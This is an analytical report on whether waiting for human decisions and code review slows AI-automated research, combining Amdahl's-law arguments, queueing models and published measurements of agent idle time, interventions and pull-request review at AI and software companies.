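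*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that forecasts of rapid progress like *AI 2027*, which divides the path to superintelligence into five milestones, assume that no slow part of the work will hold back the rest. The natural reply is to ask which step is slow, must happen in sequence and cannot be avoided. A task that takes people a long time need not take AI systems long, so the slowest part of research today may not be the slowest part later. Decisions that only people are allowed to make are one of the better candidates, because they don't get faster as AI improves. Experiments are another, because some of their steps must wait for earlier ones, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

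Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that human judgement is the sequential part. In his model, agents handle the routine decisions in a task, and a person must supply the ones that the agents' training does not cover. He describes scientific progress as a chain of insights, each dependent on understanding the results of the one before. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is insight, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to ten times. Liang notes that this would fit a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years.

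The 90/10 split is an assumption, and Liang calls the model stylised. He also recognises that the limit depends on who does the thinking. An AI system that thought 100 times faster than a person could work through a year of consecutive insights in a few days. If AI systems learn to supply the insights, each one will still have to wait for the one before it, but the sequence will no longer be limited to human speed.

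In Liang's model, the number of human decisions a project needs also depends on how reliable the agent is. If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time, a run of 100 steps succeeds only 36.6% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 0.6% of the time. To keep the chance of success between checks at 80% or better, a person has to check the work every 22 steps at 99% reliability and every 4 steps at 95%. A 100-step task then needs about five checks at 99% and 25 at 95%. If every check waits until the next working day, the waiting adds up to one week at 99% and five weeks at 95%. These figures assume that mistakes are independent of each other and that the person catches them all, but they show how better agents could shorten the delay without anyone answering faster.

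### Trying every answer

An agent waiting for a decision could also carry on without it. If the choice is between a few options, it can try them all and discard the wrong ones when the person replies.

This takes little extra work when the answer arrives before the next decision comes up. In the 80-hour example, each answer takes 8 hours and the work that follows takes 13.2 hours. The company could start all three versions of the next step at once and stop two of them after 8 hours, losing no time and never running more than three versions together.

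If an agent tries every option while it waits for a researcher to decide, the computing it needs grows quickly when several decisions come up during one absence. Suppose the researcher goes home at 17:00 and the agent reaches a new decision every four hours, at 17:00, 21:00, 1:00 and 5:00. Each has three options, and what the agent can try at 21:00 depends on what it chose at 17:00. It has to run 3 branches in the first four hours, then 9, then 27, then 81. By 9:00 it has run 120 branches, of which only four lie on the path she would have chosen, so it has used 30 times as much computing as that path needed in order to save 16 hours.

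It may be practical to write the code for 81 branches, but probably not to run the experiments, because AI companies are short of chips. Faster agents make the problem worse. If decisions came up every two hours instead of every four, there would be eight in a night and 6,561 branches at the last step. Over a 64-hour weekend with a decision every four hours, there would be 43 million. The count also holds only if the agent can list the options, and when the decision is what to investigate next, the researcher may choose something that isn't on the list.

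### Guessing the answer

Following only the most likely option takes no more computing than waiting for the person and then doing the work. If the agent guesses her answer correctly 80% of the time, it has a 41% chance (0.8^4) of getting four decisions in a row right. She can keep the night's work up to the first wrong guess. On average, that is 2.4 of the four steps, worth 9.4 hours.

The agent can also combine the two methods by following its two best guesses at every decision. If her answer is one of the two 95% of the time, the agent has an 81% chance of having the whole path ready by morning.

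| What the agent does overnight | Four-hour steps it runs | Average progress by 9:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | 0 hours |
| Follows its best guess | 4 | 9.4 hours |
| Follows its two best guesses | 30 | 14.1 hours |
| Tries all three options | 120 | 16 hours |

An agent that guesses the human's decisions can recover more than half of the time lost overnight, but a much smaller share of the time lost over a weekend. If it guesses right 80% of the time, it makes four correct decisions on average before its first mistake, no matter how long it has. A weekend has room for sixteen steps, so most of them would follow from a wrong choice.

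Modern processors use the same idea. They guess which instruction will come next, work ahead, and discard the result if the guess was wrong. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) applies this to agents that are waiting for a slow tool. The model predicts what the tool will return, plans its next step from that prediction, and keeps the plan if the prediction was right. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) includes users' replies among the things an agent can predict. It also gives a formula for the time saved, which can never exceed the length of the step started early. If a person takes 16 hours to reply and the next step takes four, one correct guess saves four hours, and the agent has to guess again to save more.

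Most of these systems target waits of seconds or minutes, so their results are weak evidence of whether an agent can guess a researcher's judgement overnight. The 80% in the example is invented. The nearest evidence is a test in which Anthropic found moments when its researchers had taken a detour in their work with Claude, gave Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. It preferred Claude Mythos Preview's choice in 64% of 129 such comparisons. On another 127 moments, chosen because the researcher's next move was strong, it preferred the models' choices only about 20% of the time.

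The test measured whether the model's step was better than the researcher's, so neither number shows how often the model would guess her step correctly. But both are relevant to the effect of a wrong guess. An agent that departs from the researcher's plan may help her if she was about to take a detour, but if she had a good idea, it will often spend the night on a worse one.

### What the agent can undo

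Going ahead works only if the agent can undo its mistakes. In *TomasuLLM* (2026), an agent runs each guessed action in a private copy of its files, and the result becomes part of the real task only after a check confirms it. *AOSpec* (2026) also uses sandboxes, isolated environments that can reverse changes to files and running programs, and excludes any action whose effects the sandbox cannot contain. An agent cannot, for example, unsend an email or get back money it has spent.

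This limits guessing most when the decision is about resources. In the example at the start of the report, the researcher's manager took more than six hours to approve a trial on a large model. If her agent had predicted that he would say yes and started the trial, it would have used the chips he was meant to decide about. Preparing for each answer without acting on it is safer. *IdleSpec* (2026) describes agents that use waiting time to draft two kinds of plan, one that assumes the current step will succeed and one for recovering if it fails. Her agent could likewise have written and tested the code for the large trial while the manager was in meetings, so that the trial could start as soon as he agreed. That would have saved preparation time but not shortened the wait for his approval.

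### When human delay sets the pace

Human delay can limit a project's speed only if the next step depends on a person's answer. People can state some research goals completely in advance, so the AI needs no answers along the way, as in Anthropic's test of how fast Claude can make training code run. Liang warns that fewer goals are like this than it seems. In his example, an instruction to spend $10,000 building an app that earns $100,000 a year sounds complete until the agent proposes an app that is barely legal, or one that will collapse after six months, and the person discovers a preference she had not thought to mention.

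The wait must also be long compared with the machine's share of the cycle. An average wait of 15.2 hours adds about 3% to a three-week (504-hour) training run, but it is more than 90 times as long as a ten-minute experiment. Human delays therefore matter more as companies shorten their experiments.

Finally, the delay matters only if the agent has no good way to go ahead without the decision. It may face too many options to try them all, be poor at predicting the person's choice, or be about to do something it cannot reverse. Approving a very large training run is hard to reverse, but such runs are rare and take weeks, so waiting a day adds little to the schedule. The delay would slow research most in exploratory work with experiments of a few hours, such as finding out why a new training method fails, where each result changes the question and an experienced researcher's next idea is hard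 to guess. Even there, the company may keep making progress if it has enough other projects that do not depend on the answer.

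## How long do agents inside AI companies wait for people?

The eight hours of waiting for people in the 80-hour cycle were a guess. Most real figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have published measurements of the agents their own staff use. Anthropic has estimated what share of the time its agents spend waiting. OpenAI has measured how long its agents run and how often people have to step in, which is less direct evidence of waiting. Both companies sell the agents they measure, and they chose the definitions and judged the results themselves.

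### Four-fifths of a session

The estimate of waiting time comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly about hiring. It is based on employment records, data on AI use, staff surveys and 17 interviews. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, two of the paper's four authors are economists at Anthropic, one teaches at MIT's business school and one works for the software company Atlassian.

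Press accounts of the finding differ. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* and BusinessToday's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* report that Claude spends around 80% of interactive session time waiting for human input. Interactive sessions are those an employee directs, and the company counts autonomous agents separately. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in sessions come from agents waiting for people, which would be a much weaker result. If a ten-hour session included two hours of delay, 80% of that delay would be 1.6 hours, or 16% of the session.

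The first version, in which Claude works for 12 minutes of each hour that a session is open, is probably right. Hochstein (2026) writes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a commentary on the paper, that agents spend more time waiting for people than working. At that ratio, and all else equal, a session would finish five times as fast if people answered instantly, but only 1.25 times as fast if Claude worked infinitely fast.

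The share of time agents spend waiting for people depends on when a session is counted as over. If an engineer leaves a session open at 17:00 and types her next instruction at 9:00 the next day, that adds sixteen hours of waiting, even if she needed nothing from the agent overnight. Counting each session as over after half an hour of inactivity would give a much lower share.

Sessions could also be idle because people are away or because they are busy with other agents. Suppose one engineer gives an agent an hour's work, then spends four hours in meetings before she replies. Another runs five agents, each of which works for ten minutes and then needs ten minutes of his attention, so he returns to each one every fifty minutes. In both cases, each agent works a fifth of the time. The first engineer could speed up her work by answering sooner, but the second is already answering without a break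 and would get as much done with two agents as with five.

Anthropic's staff seem to include many people like the second engineer. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the company's research organisations, the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. If each agent's session was idle 80% of the time, six hours of active work would mean 30 hours of open sessions per employee hour, while six hours that included waiting would mean only about 1.2 hours of active work. Anthropic's phrase "hours worked by AI agents" suggests that the six hours include only active work.

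Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what agents produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. One engineer described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, which presumably leaves less time to answer agents.

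Some employees have responded by building tools to keep track of their agents. The share of interactive sessions that went to setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to BusinessToday.

Hochstein points out that the paper does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. As with idle chips, an idle session matters little if the employee has others running. Despite the waiting, the number of code changes that each engineer submitted rose about fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026, although the authors caution that more code is not necessarily better code. Financial Express reports that the paper also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not, and that the adopters' output of code rose sharply.

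### Two agents running day and night

OpenAI measures the hours its agents run, which should leave out the time they spend waiting for people. Its September post reported 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August. Its November update, *The jagged frontier*, reported 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

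Comparing the two figures directly understates the growth, because the earlier one is per workday and the later one is averaged over calendar days, including weekends. For a researcher who works five days a week, 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day is about 8 per workday. If both figures are averages for the same group, running time grew by a factor of about 2.6 after mid-August, not 1.8.

At eight hours each, 5.7 agent-workdays come to 45.6 hours. Two agents running almost nonstop could do that much in a day, and so could six agents running a little under eight hours each. OpenAI's researchers do some of both. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of them ran at least four agents at once and over 10% ran at least 16, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's September count of simultaneous agents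 included helpers that a researcher's own agents had started, so four agents at once may all be working on one task.

Heavy use of agents has spread quickly. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June, the top 1% of the company's daily users of Codex, its coding agent, regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day. A few months later, the average researcher had reached three-quarters of that. Use is still very uneven, so the average running time is a poor guide to the typical researcher's. In October, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, while those of the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

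Running time also includes hours an agent spends working in the wrong direction. If an agent misreads its instructions at 19:00 and the researcher notices at 9:30 the next morning, OpenAI's measure counts fourteen and a half hours of work and no waiting. Her project still loses the night, as it would have if the agent had stopped to ask her a question and waited for the answer.

A survey suggests that the gain to research is much smaller than the elevenfold rise in agent hours since May. OpenAI asked members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing. If a team's output is proportional to its size, six people with the agents produce about as much as ten without them, or roughly 1.7 times as much per person. The questions were hypothetical,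 only 101 people answered, and a team without frontier agents might still have older ones.

### How often people step in

OpenAI's two posts measure human help differently. The September post reports that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved an intervention. The November post estimates the share of all tasks in which agents succeeded on their own. From March to October, that share rose from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks and from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks.

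Both findings can be true. Suppose agents attempt 100 long tasks and succeed at 75, 35 of them without help. People stepped in on the other 40 successes, or 53% of the 75. The remaining 25 tasks failed, with or without help.

Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, describes agents as failing 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model for users. But OpenAI's figure is a 25% success rate without help. Agents may have completed some of the other tasks after a researcher corrected them, which would have taken the researcher's time but still produced a result.

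Agents did far better on some kinds of work than on others:

| Type of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving models | 25% |

The two strongest tasks are also ones where human delay can set research back. Training runs continue overnight while people who could spot a fault are asleep, and a technical question often holds up the researcher who asks it. OpenAI's September post describes teams that used to hold office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Traffic also fell in a main internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took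 over that traffic. Agents seem to have reduced the time researchers spend waiting for each other, although OpenAI has not said by how many hours.

Projects that need new infrastructure, at the bottom of the table, still have to wait for people. According to Infobae, some researchers told OpenAI that agents lack research taste and produce poor work that people have to review closely before the company uses it at scale.

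The trend is less certain than the exact percentages suggest. In the September data, an AI classifier read the sessions, judged the outcomes and estimated how long each task would take a person. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. The company also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If researchers learned to give agents the tasks they do well, the success rate would rise even if the agents did not improve.

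Neither post gives the length of an intervention. A researcher who is watching may correct an agent within a minute, while one who has gone home may not do so until the next morning. OpenAI counts both the same way.

The September post describes a case in which people held up a whole line of work. On August 7, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI required staff to run the model only in more secure environments. Over the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by a further 59%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the computing this freed, so Astra research slowed but total computing use barely changed. This supports the view that companies find other uses for resources while one project waits, but it is weaker evidence that those uses are equally valuable.

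### Forty-five seconds at a time

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how customers, a much larger group than the company's own staff, use its coding agent, Claude Code. The paper divides each session into turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had hardly changed for months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

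Anthropic did not report how long sessions wait for people between turns. But when turns are this short, even a small delay leaves a session mostly idle. If Claude works for 45 seconds and the user takes three minutes to read the result and reply, the session is idle 80% of the time. After a 45-minute turn, the user would have to take three hours to produce the same share. Anthropic's 80% figure for its own staff could therefore come from many short pauses during the working day, long ones overnight, or both. Only the long pauses resemble the unread summary in the thirty-hour loop.

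The study also found that, among Anthropic's employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A separate Anthropic study from December 2025 found that Claude Code generally took about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier. These figures are a year old, and more recent agents probably do more between interventions.

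Agents can spend more time waiting even when people intervene less often. Five questions that are each answered within three minutes delay a session by at most fifteen minutes, while one question that arrives just after the engineer has left delays it by sixteen hours. The drop from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions would shorten projects considerably if the ones that disappeared used to wait overnight, but hardly at all if someone at her desk used to answer them quickly.

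Experience also changes how people supervise. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, did this in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose above 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This causes less waiting because the agent can keep working while a person watches.

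People leave agents alone more often on difficult work, too. Anthropic looked at individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Some human involvement was present in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Claude classified the actions and tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

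Some of the remaining waits look avoidable. Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more independence than people give them. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose smoothly across model releases, whereas Anthropic would have expected sudden jumps if ability alone determined it. Only 0.8% of the actions in the same data appeared to be irreversible, so in most cases an agent could have gone ahead and let a person undo the result later. However, these agents worked mainly on software, and Anthropic could see only individual actions. A research agent that starts a large training run uses chip time that nobody can recover.

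### Permission, direction or the next task

A stopped agent may need permission to continue, or it may need a person to choose a direction or correct a mistake. It may also have finished and be waiting for another task. These stops can slow research by different amounts. An agent that lacks permission has unfinished work that it could resume at once, while an agent that has finished may not be delaying anything, since the researcher might not need that session again.

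Anthropic's autonomy study comes closest to separating these cases. Claude sorted 500,000 completed turns by why it had stopped, and the most common reasons were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Direction |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Information |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Direction |
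| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | Permission |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission |

Claude sought permission in 23% of these stops and direction in 48%, so a company that gave its agents every password and approval in advance would prevent less than a quarter of them. Choices between approaches are harder to remove because they depend on the person's judgement. Claude also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so harder research may bring more stops. Anthropic cautions that some of Claude's questions may have been unnecessary.

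People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or correct it, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% came when the user had changed the requirements. The agent was running when these interruptions happened, so the loss is the work done since the mistake, which a measure of idle time doesn't include.

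Both lists count stops, not how long each one lasts. An approval may take a few seconds, while a choice between two research approaches may wait for a meeting. If approvals were quick and choices slow, permission would account for far less than 23% of the waiting. It could also account for more, if requests for access have to go to another team.

The other measurements separate the cases less well. Anthropic's 80% is a single share of time that combines different kinds of waiting, including waits for instructions, decisions, feedback and approvals, according to BusinessToday. OpenAI's interventions are mostly corrections and directions that people gave during the work, and OpenAI gives no durations for them. Its agent-workdays exclude waiting. None of these figures isolates the time an agent spends idle after finishing a task, which could be a large part of the 80%.

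An average wait doesn't distinguish stops that hold up a project from stops that don't. An employee may leave an agent waiting for a day because its result is unimportant, or because she has gone home and the next experiment depends on her reply, and both add the same number of hours. Anthropic already records when each turn begins and ends, so it could publish the gaps between turns by time of day and reason for stopping. That would show how much of the 80% falls at night or on weekends, and how much consists of pauses of a few minutes while someone reads.

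## What happens when AI output arrives faster than people can check it?

An agent can wait hours for an answer from someone who is at her desk the whole time, because she has other agents' work to check first. This kind of delay grows as more work arrives. Giving researchers twice as many agents can lengthen the wait for each answer, even if they work the same hours and just as hard.

### One reviewer and a queue

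Suppose one person checks the results that a group of agents sends her. Each check takes ten minutes on average, so she can clear six results an hour. If three arrive every hour, she is busy only half the time, but sometimes two or three arrive close together and the later ones have to wait. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from a result's arrival to the end of its check is:

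mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If a reviewer can check six outputs an hour and three arrive each hour, the average output takes 20 minutes from arrival to the end of its check, and half of that is waiting.

The formula follows from two equations relating the mean time, T, to the average number of results in the queue, L, which includes the one being checked. A new result waits for an average of L others and then for its own check, so T = (L + 1) / capacity. Each result stays for T on average, so L = arrivals × T. Substituting for L and solving for T gives the formula.

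| Results arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average number in the queue | Mean time per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 1 | 20 minutes |
| 4.5 | 75% | 3 | 40 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 5 | 1 hour |
| 5.5 | 92% | 11 | 2 hours |
| 5.9 | 98% | 59 | 10 hours |

The delay rises sharply before the reviewer runs out of time. At five arrivals an hour, she still has ten free minutes in every hour, but a result takes six times as long to get through review as the check itself takes. Increasing arrivals by 18% makes that delay ten times longer. Above six an hour, the queue keeps growing. At eight, it grows by two results an hour and reaches 80 by the end of a forty-hour week, which is more than thirteen hours of checking.

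The model assumes that results arrive at random and that most checks are short while a few are long. The reviewer takes results in order, never skips one, and works at the same pace however long the queue gets. If every check took exactly ten minutes, the mean time at five arrivals an hour would fall from 60 minutes to 35. If two reviewers shared one queue receiving ten results an hour, it would be 33 minutes. The mean time would be longer if results came in batches, as when a night's experiments all finish before morning. In all these cases, the delay still climbs steeply as reviewers approach full load.

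The queue has a maximum length if each agent waits for a person to check its result before continuing, as in a research loop where every step depends on the last. Five agents can then have at most five results waiting, and new results arrive more slowly as more agents wait. Agents that start another task after handing in a result keep adding to the queue.

As work piles up, reviewers ask colleagues to help, read less carefully, or let some work through unread. An overloaded team may therefore have longer waits, more reviewers or less thorough checks, and software teams have had all of these.

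### Longer waits at 700 companies

Software teams provide good data on checking because their tools record when each change arrives and when someone approves it. A programmer proposes a change to shared code in a pull request. A colleague usually reads it, may ask for corrections, and approves it. The programmer then merges it into the shared code.

Two Harvard economists, Fiona Chen and James Stratton, studied how this process changed when companies adopted coding agents. They used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work. The data covered 300 million work events at more than 700 companies between 2021 and March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. Because companies adopted agents at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at recent adopters with changes at other companies, according to TecnoAndroid's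 *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*.

With agents, companies produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for corrections almost doubled, and reviewers wrote 35% more comments per pull request. (TechRadar's opening summary gives 49% for comments, but its text and the other reports give 35%.) The share of employees who reviewed code rose by 14%. Despite the extra code, companies did not close significantly more of the "issues" and "epics" that represent tasks and large features in planning software.

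The queue model can account for a delay of this size. With 23% more pull requests and 14% more reviewers, each reviewer had about 8% more to read. In the one-reviewer model, 8% more work lengthens the mean time by 49% if the reviewer was already busy 81% of the time. The workload probably grew by more than 8%, because reviewers also wrote more comments and asked for more corrections. If so, the model could produce the same delay with reviewers who had been busy less than 81% of the time.

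But reviewers may not cause the whole delay. Those ten days include the time authors take to correct their code, and automatic tests can also hold up a change. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* describes an analysis by CircleCI, which runs such tests for software teams. Test activity rose 59%, but activity on the main branch, the shared version of the code, fell 7% for the median team. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years.

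The evidence on finished work is weaker than the evidence on waiting, because a change that is not statistically significant could still be a modest increase. Chen and Stratton also warn that agents are new and that many companies are still working out how to use them, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026). They expect much of the bottleneck to shrink if AI code improves enough to need less review, although their data do not yet show this. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* quotes an engineer they interviewed, who said that there is only one bottleneck at a time, so faster coding moves it somewhere else.

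### Thinner checks at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise may have had other causes, and after removing changes that affected the whole company in a given month, the paper's estimate is that AI multiplied each developer's output by about 1.46.

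The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. If reviewers had already been using more than half of their available review time, the queue model would predict a backlog that never stopped growing.

The company avoided this by having people check less. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything in both periods.

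Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives rough estimates of how review changed. Reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, only slightly more than the growth in the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. Approvals without a comment tripled, and pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Each person's capacity for careful review seems to have been nearly fixed, so most of the extra work got a quick approval or no human review.

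Other data point to less thorough human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time, even on code with no trace of AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without AI and a somewhat smaller share of those with it, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people caused it. Among contributors the paper classes as fleet operators, presumably those running many agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Agents were not yet in use in early 2024, so they are not the only reason these contributors get little review.

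AI reviewers can do some of the waiting reviews, but the evidence that they shorten the queue is mixed. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that reviews were faster in some groups of projects that used AI reviewers. But in a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up.

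Quality did not obviously suffer at the company He and colleagues studied. Developers merged 85% of pull requests at the end, compared with 91% before, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. But a company that approves most changes without comment will merge most of them, and developers reverse a change only if someone notices a problem. He and colleagues therefore rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

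*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) followed agents' code after it was merged and found the heaviest maintenance burden in projects that often merged such code without review. This does not prove that skipping reviews caused the burden, because poorly run projects might both skip reviews and write worse code. But it does suggest that inadequate checking can save time at first and create more work much later.

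### From code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied whether additional code becomes software that people can install. They used records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Because so many programmers now use AI, they compared each developer who adopted it with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

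Developers who adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, then agents that work on their own wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code as before. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human effort needed at each stage. They use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily AI output can replace that effort. An elasticity of zero would mean that the two combine only in fixed proportions, like frames and wheels in a bicycle factory, where extra frames are useless without extra wheels. A very high elasticity would mean that AI output could replace the human effort. They estimate 0.25, which is close to the bicycle case.

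A simplified example with one stage shows the consequence. Suppose code and human effort both start at 1 and matter equally. An elasticity of 0.25 gives:

output = ((code⁻³ + effort⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays at 1, then 2.8 times as much code multiplies output by 1.24, and unlimited code multiplies it by only 1.26. The equal weights are invented, and the full model has several stages, but the example shows why more code soon adds almost nothing to output if human effort stays the same.

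The pattern fits a human bottleneck, but Demirer and colleagues infer that bottleneck from the output at each stage, not from the time people take to review. Releases rose 30%, but one release can contain any number of improvements, so the number of new features may have risen more. AI may also write longer code for the same feature, which would inflate the 17.3 figure.

They also checked four app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. They cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or users need time to find them. Faster review adds little if nobody uses the software.

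### Why the results differ

| Study | Pull requests | Review | Finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton | Up 23% | Time to merge up 49% | No significant rise in closed tasks and features |
| He and colleagues | 2.09 times as many per developer, about 1.46 times due to AI | Human review down from 89% to 68% of pull requests | About 2.1 times as many feature pull requests per developer |
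| Demirer and colleagues | 2.5 times as many per developer | Not measured | 1.3 times as many releases |

The gains in pull requests differ partly because the studies cover different people. Chen and Stratton average over hundreds of companies, some of which had barely begun to use agents. The company that He and colleagues studied gave its developers unlimited AI budgets and a public target that counted pull requests, and the researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound. Demirer and colleagues follow individuals who chose to adopt the tools, often on public projects.

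The estimated gain also depends on the statistical technique. When He and colleagues averaged over all the months after a developer adopted AI, their estimates ranged from about 14% to 42%, which includes Chen and Stratton's 23%. The larger figures for the same company reflect developers' heavier use of AI by April 2026.

Review times are also hard to compare. He and colleagues found that pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging, after adjusting for author, month and size. This comparison would not show a slowdown that affected every review in the company, such as one caused by a flood of AI code. Chen and Stratton compare companies before and after adoption, so their 49% would include such a slowdown. The company He and colleagues studied was also letting more work bypass human reviewers, which kept its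 delays down.

When Jellyfish described an earlier draft of Chen and Stratton's paper, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, it said its own data showed pull requests moving faster, not more slowly. This is probably because the earlier data included fewer agents and more tools that only help a person type, so reviewers had less extra code to read. In both versions, companies did not finish significantly more features.

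The measures of finished work count different things. A feature pull request may be one of twenty that a large feature needs, so developers could open twice as many pull requests without completing more features. Chen and Stratton count completed entries in planning software, which is closer to what a company wants, but teams can change how much work one entry covers. This is less likely to explain their results, because they found no change in the size or complexity of entries after companies adopted AI.

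### Months of reading from weeks of research

Research results can pile up in the same way. In an experiment at Purdue University, described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to make useful progress without stopping. They supplied no scientific ideas, and a fresh agent reviewed every result.

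Within weeks, AI agents produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, along with proposals for laboratory experiments in a sixth. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that reviewing everything would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they don't claim that the rest is correct or new.

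If one month of agent output takes four months to review, the backlog grows by three months of reading for every month the agents run. The four months are an assumption, but the backlog grows whenever reviewing the work takes longer than producing it. Gusev and Bernal Neira add that for some results they may lack the ability, as well as the time, to decide what to trust. In that case, working longer hours would not clear the backlog.

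The backlog does not necessarily slow the agents, which can build on results that no person has read. People also build on results before reviewers have finished checking them. OpenAI's agents produced their Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours, and converting it to a form that a computer could check, then checking it, took another 17. Independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page report when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote about it later that month. By then, other researchers had written two papers that took the construction as given and examined what it depended on. They would have to revise or abandon some of that work if reviewers found a serious mistake.

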